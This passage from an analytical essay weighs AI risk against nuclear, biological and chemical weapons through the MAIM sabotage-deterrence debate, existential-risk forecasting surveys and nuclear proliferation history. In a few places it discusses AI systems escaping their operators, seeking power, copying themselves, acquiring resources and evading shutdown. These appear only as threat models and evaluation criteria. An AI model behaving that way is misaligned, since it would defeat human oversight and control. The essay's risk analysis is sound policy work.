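MAIM is partly a forecast and partly advice. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to threaten sabotage whatever anyone recommends, and they want to make those threats less dangerous through agreed limits, graduated responses, regular talks and inspections.

The arrangement works only if several conditions hold. Each side needs to see enough of the other's work and be able to disrupt it, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that governments could deliberately improve both abilities. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identifies as a key assumption that rivals can detect and interrupt progress at some stage before anyone has built a smarter-than-human system. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that leaders also have to believe in the arrangement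 before it can restrain them.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven things that make MAD effective and argue that MAIM lacks some of them and may lack the rest. The last column gives answers that Hendrycks and Khoja offer or that follow from their account.

| What makes MAD work | Objection to MAIM | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line: a nuclear attack | AI improves by small steps, none of which obviously justifies a response | Fully automated AI research could be the line, and vague lines can also deter |
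| Visible attacks | A rival may hide a project, or outsiders may misjudge its power | Today's data centres are too large and hot to hide easily, and inspections would help |
| A known attacker | Attacks that use AI may be hard to trace | Fear of sabotage deters even if nobody can trace it |
| Forces that survive a first strike | Nobody knows whether they would survive an attack using advanced AI | MAIM acts before an attack and does not depend on retaliation |
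| Retaliation that almost certainly succeeds | A state can rebuild or protect its data centres | Protection takes time and money, which slows the project |
| Weapons that stay under control | People may lose control of AI | This gives rivals, and even allies, another reason to object |
| Shared understanding | Few governments think in these terms | Security officials in both the United States and China will grasp the stakes |

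### Whether sabotage would deter anyone

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a problem of incentives. A state loses its AI project whether it gives it up or carries on and suffers sabotage, so it may as well carry on.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that a nuclear first strike would be worth 100 to the attacker if nobody hit back, and that retaliation would cost it 1,000. If r is the chance of retaliation, attacking pays on average only if

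(1 − r) × 100 > r × 1,000

A 10% chance of retaliation is enough to make the attack a bad bet. Now suppose that winning the AI race is also worth 100, that the project costs 5, and that sabotage destroys the project but does no other damage. If q is the chance that sabotage succeeds, racing pays on average if

(1 − q) × 100 > 5

In this case, sabotage has to be at least 95% reliable to deter. Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), the threatened punishment is far larger than what an attacker could gain, so even a doubtful threat works. The threat under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is mainly that the attempt will be made to fail, and an attempt that will probably fail can still be worth making.

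Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined racer would also have to pay to protect its data centres and would face mounting pressure from other states. If this raised the cost of racing from 5 to 40, sabotage would need to be only 60% reliable. They add that MAIM could help even against a state that nothing deters, by slowing it down and revealing its intentions. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes MAIM much less like MAD.

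They acknowledge the difference, describing MAIM as preemption and comparing it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is apt, but it exposes a weakness in MAIM, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both do. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore be too afraid of the consequences to sabotage an American project, in which case its threat would not deter anyone, or it might carry out the sabotage and start a war.

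Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger of war comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are right that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could cause a war in any race. But a government deciding whether to adopt MAIM needs to know whether announcing the threat would make war more or less likely, and it can't learn this from history because no past case is similar enough. The decades without nuclear war are not evidence for MAIM, because MAD works differently.

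The proposed red line is also uncertain. Hendrycks and colleagues would draw it at "intelligence recursion", when AI systems carry out AI research and development without human involvement. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks going from there to superintelligence might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years. Even if they are right, outsiders may never be able to agree that a company has crossed the line if it automates its research gradually.

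MAIM would probably be temporary, since better chips and algorithms should eventually let developers do more in smaller, less conspicuous facilities. *Against racing to AGI* makes this point, and Hendrycks and Khoja themselves hope only for some years of restraint, until states can agree on something more verifiable. *Against racing to AGI* also warns that states in a standoff would want AI systems that strongly favour their own side and police its rivals, and that training systems to do this might make those systems more inclined to seek power.

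Some RAND analysts draw almost the opposite advice from the cold war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, whereas MAIM depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favours mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. MAD can inspire both policies because it combined exposed cities with protected forces. Nuclear history does not show whether a data centre is more like the cities or the forces.

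### Whether the thing can act by itself

A warhead never tries to launch itself, and states have found ways to make accidents and theft less dangerous. One is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents unauthorised detonation. Klyman and Piliero write that the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union, and quote Jason Matheny, a former White House official, who wants an equivalent for AI that rivals would want each other to use.

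A lock on a warhead only has to stop people, but if those who expect AI to become an independent actor are right, a lock on an AI system might also have to stop the system itself. Deterrence might not work on a system that had escaped its operators, because it relies on leaders having cities, armies and their own lives to lose, and the system might have nothing comparable. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) could help only earlier, by discouraging a government from building such a system.

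If the sceptics are right and AI remains a tool, this difference from nuclear weapons largely disappears. But much of the reason for comparing the two disappears as well, because the danger would then depend on how people used AI.

### Are biological weapons the closer match?

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI to nuclear technology because the consequences of both could be worldwide and irreversible. It sees the key difference in how fast AI spreads. Pathogens are a better comparison for spread, because they can reproduce and model weights can be copied, while warheads can't multiply in either way. Once a pathogen or a set of weights has left the laboratory, controls on that laboratory do little to stop it spreading.

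As with AI, governments cannot simply shut down or take over biological research with dangerous uses, because it goes on in universities and companies and overlaps heavily with medicine. A contagious weapon could also infect the country that released it, much as an AI system beyond anyone's control could harm the country that built it. This gives rivals a shared reason for restraint, even if neither threatens the other.

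The comparison has limits of its own:

- A model's weights do not copy themselves. An AI system that could arrange its own copying, chips and electricity would be much more like a pathogen.
- An infection harms its host, while most copies of an AI model do ordinary work. The number of copies is therefore a poor measure of the harm.
- Epidemics fade, whereas copies of a model can go on working indefinitely.
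- Companies profit from spreading AI, and hardly anyone profits from spreading a disease.

Klyman and Piliero suggest borrowing from how governments review dangerous biological research. Before releasing an advanced model, a company would have to assess the model's risks in a secure facility, under standards like those for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. They also mention the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons, as a possible model for international control. The convention is not an encouraging example, because it has no inspection agency and did not stop the Soviet biological weapons programme.

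Biology is the better analogy for misuse and for the spread of copied models. Nuclear history is more useful for understanding rivalry between great powers, because AI, like nuclear weapons, may decide which of them is strongest. Neither analogy helps with loss of control, because neither shows how a system that could plan would behave.

### Chemical weapons and dual-use industry

The history of chemical weapons suggests that a common objection to the nuclear analogy, that AI is too widely useful for arms control, is overstated. Some of the gases that armies used in the First World War were already ordinary industrial products, and factories still handle large amounts of chemicals that could serve as weapons or as ingredients for them. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 defines a chemical weapon largely by its intended purpose, so a substance that is legal in a factory can be illegal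 in a shell. Companies accept declarations and inspections as a normal part of doing business.

Fujimoto and Benz agree that chemical treaties offer useful lessons for AI, but they base their own argument on nuclear arms control. They give three reasons: the stakes are comparable, hostile superpowers have a long record of agreements, and AI researchers already have intuitions about nuclear deterrence. Those intuitions make the analogy easy to explain, but they don't make it more accurate.

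A rule based on purpose would be harder to enforce for AI than for chemicals. An inspector can measure how much of a chemical a factory holds and check whether its products account for that amount. An AI model may help many legitimate chemists and one poisoner without leaving any physical stock to measure. A state that gives up chemical weapons can also destroy them in front of witnesses, but nobody can prove that they have deleted the last copy of a file.

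## What experts and forecasters estimate

Physical models can show how many people a given disaster might kill but not how likely it is, and historical analogy supplies no numbers at all. Researchers who want probabilities therefore have to ask people for them. The best-known early estimates are Toby Ord's. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 10% from AI, 3.3% from engineered pandemics, 0.1% from nuclear war, and one in six from all causes combined.

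By Ord's estimates, AI is a hundred times more likely than nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, a category that includes some disasters people survive. The estimates are one philosopher's judgement, published before chatbots were in common use.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute collected estimates from a much larger group. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some of the experts specialised in AI, nuclear weapons or biology, and others in existential risk generally. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then debated in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, and debated again after the organisers merged the groups. The organisers also gave prizes for good written arguments. The main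 published figures are medians from the last of the tournament's four stages.

Forecasting contests normally reward accurate predictions, but forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades. The organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring for every question about years after 2030. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. For example, a participant might put a risk at 3% but expect the median superforecaster to say 0.5%. The score would then depend on how close the 0.5% was to the superforecasters' actual median.

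Reciprocal scoring grades forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' answers, because people who understand the evidence should also know what other informed people will conclude. To test the method, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, randomly assigned forecasters to different scoring methods. Those who used reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those scored on real outcomes, and both groups did better than a control group. But the test needed questions whose answers could be checked. On a question about 2100, forecasters who share a mistake can predict one another's answers perfectly and earn high scores.

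Hadshar's summary, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the results for 2100 from superforecasters and AI specialists. A companion summary by the institute gives the figures for nuclear specialists, and its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the specialists' totals for all causes. Extinction here means a world population below 5,000.

| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction as a share of catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, specialists | Extinction, specialists |
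|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 1 in 54 | 8% | 0.55% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 1 in 6 | 12% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1 in 80 | – | – |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% | 1 in 9 | 20% | 6% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons about twice as likely as AI to cause a global catastrophe, but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction. The ranking reverses because the chance of extinction is the product of two others:

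chance of extinction = chance of catastrophe × chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction

For nuclear weapons, a 4% chance of catastrophe times a 1/54 chance that it would kill everyone gives a 0.074% chance of extinction. For AI, 2.13% times about 1/6 gives roughly 0.38%. The fractions are approximate because each comes from dividing one median by another. Participants thought a nuclear war would probably spare remote places and much of the southern hemisphere, and many doubted that a severe nuclear winter would follow. Fewer thought that an AI catastrophe would leave survivors, though some argued that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to hunt down isolated communities.

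The specialists' risk estimates are higher for AI than for nuclear weapons on both measures, but about 30 AI specialists made the AI estimates and 13 nuclear specialists made the nuclear ones.

There is less evidence on biology. The organisers feared that open discussion might spread dangerous ideas, so they asked about catastrophic pathogens in a separate survey and did not ask respondents for their reasons. According to Williams, only seven biology specialists answered it after the tournament. Their median estimate for the risk of extinction from natural and engineered pathogens together was 1.01%, more than eighty times the superforecasters' 0.012%. The tournament produced no estimate for chemical weapons because the only human-made risks it covered were AI, nuclear weapons and biology.

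Although the superforecasters' probabilities for AI risk were low, both they and the experts gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. The superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of the risks. They apparently thought AI risk was more neglected than nuclear risk.

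### Why the two sides did not converge

Few participants had changed their minds after four months of argument, even with money on offer for persuading others. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers tested whether the groups disagreed because the superforecasters did not expect very capable AI this century. They asked people to suppose that AI able to replace human labour generally would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI specialists' rose from 2% to 6%. The specialists' figure was still six times as high, so most of the disagreement must be about what such AI would do.

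A later study, Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, brought together 22 people from opposite ends of the debate. Rodriguez and Harris (2024) report the outcome in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with the institute's research director. The concerned group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Participants hardly converged after spending perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, though Karger thinks they came to understand each other's arguments well.

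The researchers also looked for events before 2030 that might resolve the disagreement. Knowing the answer to the best single question would, on average, close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap. The sceptics would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, if an independent evaluator found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown, but they gave such a finding only about a 1% chance by 2030.

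The two groups were closer on other forecasts than on their headline numbers. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the sceptics gave 30%. The sceptics also consider AI dangerous, but they expect any disaster to take much longer to arrive, which would leave more time to prevent it.

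*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) offers a less flattering explanation for the deadlock in the tournament. People who expect no embarrassing feedback may look mainly for evidence that confirms what they already think. As evidence, the paper reports that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. These results count against the worried participants, though someone who expected dangerous AI to arrive only after some decades would also show the first pattern.

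### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened.

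| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average of the four | 9.7% | 24.6% |

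Anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed all four, so these failures are not independent. The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected clean hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and they expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least thirty times the actual amount.

Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual participants could not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Such rules do well when most questions concern rare events or slow-moving quantities, but they would not identify the year in which a catastrophe occurred.

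The institute found practically no correlation between the accuracy of people's short-range forecasts and their estimates of any long-range risk, including extinction. Short-range accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer either side's figures for 2100.

The superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress, and by their own answers, faster progress means more danger. Correcting this error would raise their 2022 estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. But even when they assumed very capable AI by 2070, their estimate was no higher than 1%, so the error about speed cannot explain why they were so much less worried than the specialists.

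### What the nuclear record can support

The tournament's participants disagreed about which past events to count when forecasting nuclear risk, even though eight decades of history should make nuclear weapons easier to forecast than AI. Some counted zero relevant events, since no nuclear attack has come near to killing 10% of humanity. Others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two uses in 77 years. One team noted that this choice could change the forecast tenfold or more.

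Some of those who started from zero used the rule of three. If an event has never happened in n independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its chance per trial is below about 3/n. With 77 years and no catastrophe, that gives

3 ÷ 77 = 3.9% a year

At that rate a catastrophe by 2100 would be almost certain. The rule gives only an upper limit, and the true rate could be a thousand times lower. Eight decades without a nuclear catastrophe therefore rule out very little. Participants who were more worried pointed to Cold War near misses, but nobody can measure how close each one came to catastrophe.

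*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear specialists so far, with 110 experts and 41 superforecasters. The median expert put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045 at 5%, the median superforecaster at 1% and the median member of the American public at 10%. The typical expert or superforecaster spent nine hours on the study's two surveys.

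The experts spread the risk fairly evenly over five possible conflicts: Russia and NATO, China and the United States, the Korean peninsula, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. The median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought that an invasion would roughly double the nuclear risk. The median expert also thought that governments could halve the risk by adopting six practical policies, including emergency communication links between leaders and national reviews of safeguards against accidental use.

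Ten million deaths is about one eightieth of the threshold for a global catastrophe, so the survey's 5% is not directly comparable with the tournament's 8%. Superforecasters in 2024 gave 1% over about twenty years, or 0.05% a year. Those in 2022 gave 4% over 78 years, which is also 0.05% a year, for an event eighty times as deadly. The more likely explanation seems to be that people cannot tell such small probabilities apart with much precision. The alternative is that superforecasters think almost any nuclear war that killed 10 million people would go on to kill 800 million.

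A single outcome reveals little about a forecaster's accuracy. In a 2005 survey, 79 security experts gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, and none occurred. That result is consistent with their estimate, since an event with a 20% chance fails to happen four times in five. It would only slightly favour a rival forecast of 1%, which would have given a 99% chance of no attack, compared with the experts' 80%.

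### AI and human-caused epidemics

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how AI might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic, whether accidental or deliberate. The results are in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median expert put the chance of such an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3%. The median estimate was 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of specialists on a written test of troubleshooting in virus research.

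Most participants expected this to happen after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, found that an OpenAI model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that they should then have multiplied their estimate by five.

There are reasons not to take the survey's estimates so literally. An expert who imagines AI passing the test in 2026 may also imagine it gaining many other abilities, and the 1.5% reflects all of them together. It is also uncertain how well answering questions translates into success in a laboratory, and the same experts had just misjudged what AI could do. The survey is better evidence that specialists see a plausible link between AI and epidemics than of the exact size of the increase in risk.

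The experts also judged that safeguards would help. They put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a virus, but at 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. To count as a global catastrophe, an epidemic would have to be about 8,000 times as deadly as the one they considered.

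### The panel of June 2026

The most recent large set of estimates comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly to see how opinion changes. The panel has 339 experts from industry, universities and elsewhere, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The institute puts the same questions to superforecasters and the public. Its report *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of the survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

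Panel members considered different speeds of progress up to 2030. In the slow case, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid case, it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. For each case they gave the chance of a global catastrophe that AI directly caused. These are the median expert's answers:

| Progress by 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | AI's share of all catastrophic risk to 2100 |
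|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | about 30% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% | 67% |

With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The institute calculated AI's share of the risk for each person and then took the median. If an AI risk of 2% is 30% of the total, the total is nearly 7%, which leaves about 5% for everything else. In the rapid case, subtracting the 10% risk from AI from the 15% total also leaves 5%. Medians do not add and subtract exactly, but the experts appear to think that the combined risk from nuclear war, pandemics and other non-AI causes is about the same in both scenarios, and that rapid progress adds a further risk about twice as large.

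The overall risk therefore depends on how likely rapid progress is. If these were the only two cases and rapid progress had a 25% chance, the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 would be 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%. With a 50% chance it would be 6%. In the panel's previous survey, in April and May 2026, the median expert expected AI that outperforms most professionals at desk work to arrive around 2050, if it arrives this century. However, the panel has tended to underestimate how fast AI will progress. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that an Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

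Panel members gave similar reasons for thinking rapid progress is dangerous, saying it would give governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and prompt governments to act.

The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public's figure was 35%. Respondents most often expected a cyberattack or an AI error in critical infrastructure, followed by an event involving military systems. Fewer expected deliberate use of AI as a weapon, which ranked alongside transport accidents.

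Other answers concerned crime and politics:

- Losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI, nearly $21 billion in 2025, would reach $46 billion in 2031 with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress.
- Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, but this did not count because the company had already released them.
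- With rapid progress, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

The last of these is the closest the survey came to covering existential outcomes that need not kill anyone. A forecast of deaths excludes such outcomes, so the panel's 10% could be too low as an estimate of existential risk. It could also be too high, since humanity would recover from most catastrophes.

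### Individual estimates

Individual estimates differ widely, which a median does not show. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of four steps: that people can build AI capable of planning and acting strategically (65%), that they have strong reasons to use it (80%), that safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive (40%), and that some of the systems in use then seek power and do enormous damage (65%). The product is about 14%, and further steps reduced it to 5% for an existential catastrophe by 2070. Hadshar lists an estimate by Fodor of 0.0005% for extinction from AI by 2120. The two outcomes differ slightly, but not nearly enough to explain a ten-thousandfold gap.

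### How much weight the numbers can bear

Nobody has a record of forecasting events like these. Superforecasters earned their name on questions that resolved within about two years, mostly in politics and economics. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) acknowledged in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on accuracy comes too slowly and that good substitutes are hard to find. One attempt is reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' estimates. The participants who did best at it gave lower risks. The top fifth of superforecasters put AI extinction by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI specialists, only five people, put it at 0.24%. But superforecasters scored well mainly by predicting each other. They are a small community and often talk among themselves, so their scores may reflect familiarity with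 each other's views more than insight into the risks.

The wording of a question can also affect the answer more than the respondent's knowledge does. When the organisers asked members of the public about extinction in odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages, the typical answer was about a million times lower. Specialists and superforecasters are more used to small probabilities and are probably less affected by wording, but nobody has shown how much less. Karger says that researchers do not know how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events. The difference between very small estimates, such as 0.01% and 0.07%, may therefore not be meaningful, though the difference between 12% and 2% may be.

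The estimates may also depend on who took part. The organisers recruited partly through a post, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that has long treated extinction as a priority. About 42% of the experts had attended one of the movement's meetings, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and people who stay for months of debate about extinction may be unusually worried about it.

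This probably raised the experts' figures, but a sample of ordinary AI researchers could err in the other direction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read them, and the survey results fit both explanations. Temperament may also matter, since tournament participants who gave high figures for AI tended to give high figures for nuclear war and disease too. The ranking of the dangers is therefore somewhat more trustworthy than the estimates of their absolute size, because a generally gloomy person exaggerates all of them. But even the ranking depends on who is asked and whether the question is about catastrophe or extinction.

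The meaning of "catastrophe" varies across studies. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to have at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. These risks include discrimination, loss of privacy and fraud, so the study's catastrophes cannot all be events that kill a tenth of humanity. Comparing its figure directly with the panel's 1% by 2030 would wrongly suggest that experts had suddenly become much more alarmed.

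Finally, the causes overlap. Participants in the tournament named nuclear and biological weapons among the ways AI might cause a disaster, and some of the panel's experts found it hard to imagine any catastrophe that did not involve AI. The superforecasters' extinction estimates for the named causes add up to about 0.47%, less than their 1% estimate for the total, although double counting should make the sum larger. Either they attributed more than half of the risk to causes or combinations that no question covered, or their answers were inconsistent.

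The epidemic survey handled the overlap better. It asked experts for the risk of one kind of event at different levels of AI ability, rather than asking them to divide responsibility for a disaster between AI and biology. The difference between their answers measured how much risk AI adds, which depends on whether AI eases the main obstacle to such an event.

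## What has stopped states and groups from acquiring nuclear weapons

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that the world might have 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s (National Security Archive, 2025). Today it has nine. Most other governments may lack the design knowledge, the fissile material, an organisation able to run so large a project, or the will to go ahead while inspectors and rivals watch. If the main obstacle is design knowledge, an AI model that explains physics well could help them a great deal. Otherwise it would probably help much less.

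### How many countries tried

About 31 countries have at least explored a nuclear weapons programme since the late 1930s, according to *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017). Seventeen launched one, and ten acquired deliverable weapons. Even experts find these histories hard to classify. A summary of the same paper by its other publisher, for example, lists 16 programmes. South Africa later dismantled its weapons, which leaves today's nine nuclear-armed states. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up weapons, but these were Soviet ones left on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up.

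By Bleek's count, 21 countries considered nuclear weapons but never got them, and 14 of those stopped before launching a programme. Those 14 did not stop because of a technical failure, although the expected cost and difficulty may have deterred some of them. States able to build nuclear weapons have often chosen not to. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the CIA predicted that ten more nations had both the potential and the incentives to follow, according to the history website Bunk. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did.

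Nuclear weapons programmes have become less successful over time. All seven countries that started one before 1970 built a bomb, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, three succeeded, taking about 17 years, six failed, and Iran's outcome was still undecided, according to Hymans (2012) in *Botching the Bomb*. Scientific knowledge spread and computers improved enormously over the same decades, so later programmes should have been faster if knowledge had been the main obstacle.

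### What the Manhattan Project spent its money on

The table shows how the costs of the wartime American programme were divided between making fissile material and designing a weapon. The estimates cover spending to the end of 1945 and come from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, and the shares are calculated from them.

| Item | Cost at the time ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (mainly uranium enrichment) | 1,188 | 62.9% |
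| Hanford (plutonium production) | 390 | 20.6% |
| Special operating materials | 103 | 5.5% |
| Los Alamos (weapon design) | 74 | 3.9% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 3.7% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2.0% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1.4% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced the uranium and plutonium, took about 83.5% of the Manhattan Project's money, 21 times as much as Los Alamos, which designed the bombs. A later programme might divide its spending differently, because the Americans did not know which production method would work and paid for several at once. The high cost of production also does not prove that it stops states from acquiring weapons, since a rich government may simply pay it. But the figures show that making the material was an industrial undertaking and that design was a comparatively small part of the work.

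Making the material for a nuclear weapon requires large plants. More than 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a weapon's chain reaction. Uranium-235 can, but it is chemically almost identical and only about 1% lighter, so a plant has to repeat a very slight separation many times. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a state has to make it in a reactor and then extract it from intensely radioactive fuel.

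A nuclear weapons programme leaves traces. Satellites can photograph building sites and the heat from a reactor, suppliers notice orders for unusual equipment, and hundreds of employees know something about the work. Modern enrichment plants are easier to hide than those of the Second World War because they are much smaller and use far less electricity. A programme is likely to be detected at some point during its life, but it could go unnoticed in any given year.

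### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, began testing whether a country without access to classified information could design a nuclear weapon. Officials at the time spoke of the "Nth country problem" because they did not know which country would get the bomb next or how many would follow.

The laboratory chose two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They had to design a weapon that would give a small nation real influence abroad if it built a few. They could read only published material and had to avoid all contact with classified information, but they could ask for unclassified calculations and technical support. Anything they designed became secret by law as soon as they wrote it down.

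A committee of laboratory staff supervised the physicists and communicated with them only in writing, because a facial expression might have revealed that they were on the right track. The work took about three person-years over nearly three calendar years.

The physicists submitted a final design, but nobody built the weapon. The laboratory held a "hypothetical test" in April 1967, and Dobson and Selden then briefed government agencies without knowing whether their design would have worked. After their last briefing, James Frank, a veteran weapon designer, told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang". The explosion would have been of the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima.

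This is strong evidence that secrecy about design was already a weak barrier in the 1960s, but outsiders cannot check the verdict because the government has removed most of the technical content from the published reports. The three participants also ranked in the top quarter of new American doctorates in physics, and when officials asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not. Unlike the scientists at Los Alamos, they knew from the start that a bomb was possible.

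The experiment left out the hardest part of a real programme, because the physicists assumed that their imaginary country already had laboratories, workshops and a supply of fissile material. According to an appendix on costs, producing the material would be the main expense, and the plant alone would need several hundred staff. The experiment therefore showed only that capable people could complete one stage of a programme.

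### Skill that cannot be written down

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that making nuclear weapons also requires tacit knowledge, which no document can fully convey. If experienced designers and engineers died without training successors, a later generation would have to reinvent much of what they knew. In this limited sense, the world could lose the ability to make nuclear weapons even if every physics textbook survived.

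Their historical evidence comes from countries that tried to copy a design. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, passed on a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. Even with excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, the Soviet Union took four years to make a copy, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although it had scientists who had worked on the American project. Mackenzie and Spinardi add in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the physicists at Los Alamos had badly underestimated the engineering. One future Nobel laureate advised a colleague not to join because the job would be too easy, but the laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff.

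The Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium after a devastating war, so a shortage of material might explain most of the four years it took to build a bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that producing plutonium took a massive effort, but argue that the missing skills mattered too. They also interviewed American weapon designers, who insisted that computer programs could not replace human judgement. The designers' testimony is informative, but most professionals would say the same of their own work.

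The Nth Country Experiment contradicts only an extreme version of the tacit-knowledge argument. Three beginners produced a credible design from published sources, but they did not have to make anything. Frank told officials that stolen blueprints would convey some basic facts, but that passing on real understanding was much harder. Mackenzie and Spinardi do not rule out that people willing to take short cuts could make a crude device fairly quickly. They think tacit knowledge matters more when a state wants reliable, advanced weapons.

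Producing fissile material also requires tacit knowledge. Iraq bought key equipment abroad in the 1980s and then needed years to learn to operate it.

### Iraq: money, equipment and fear

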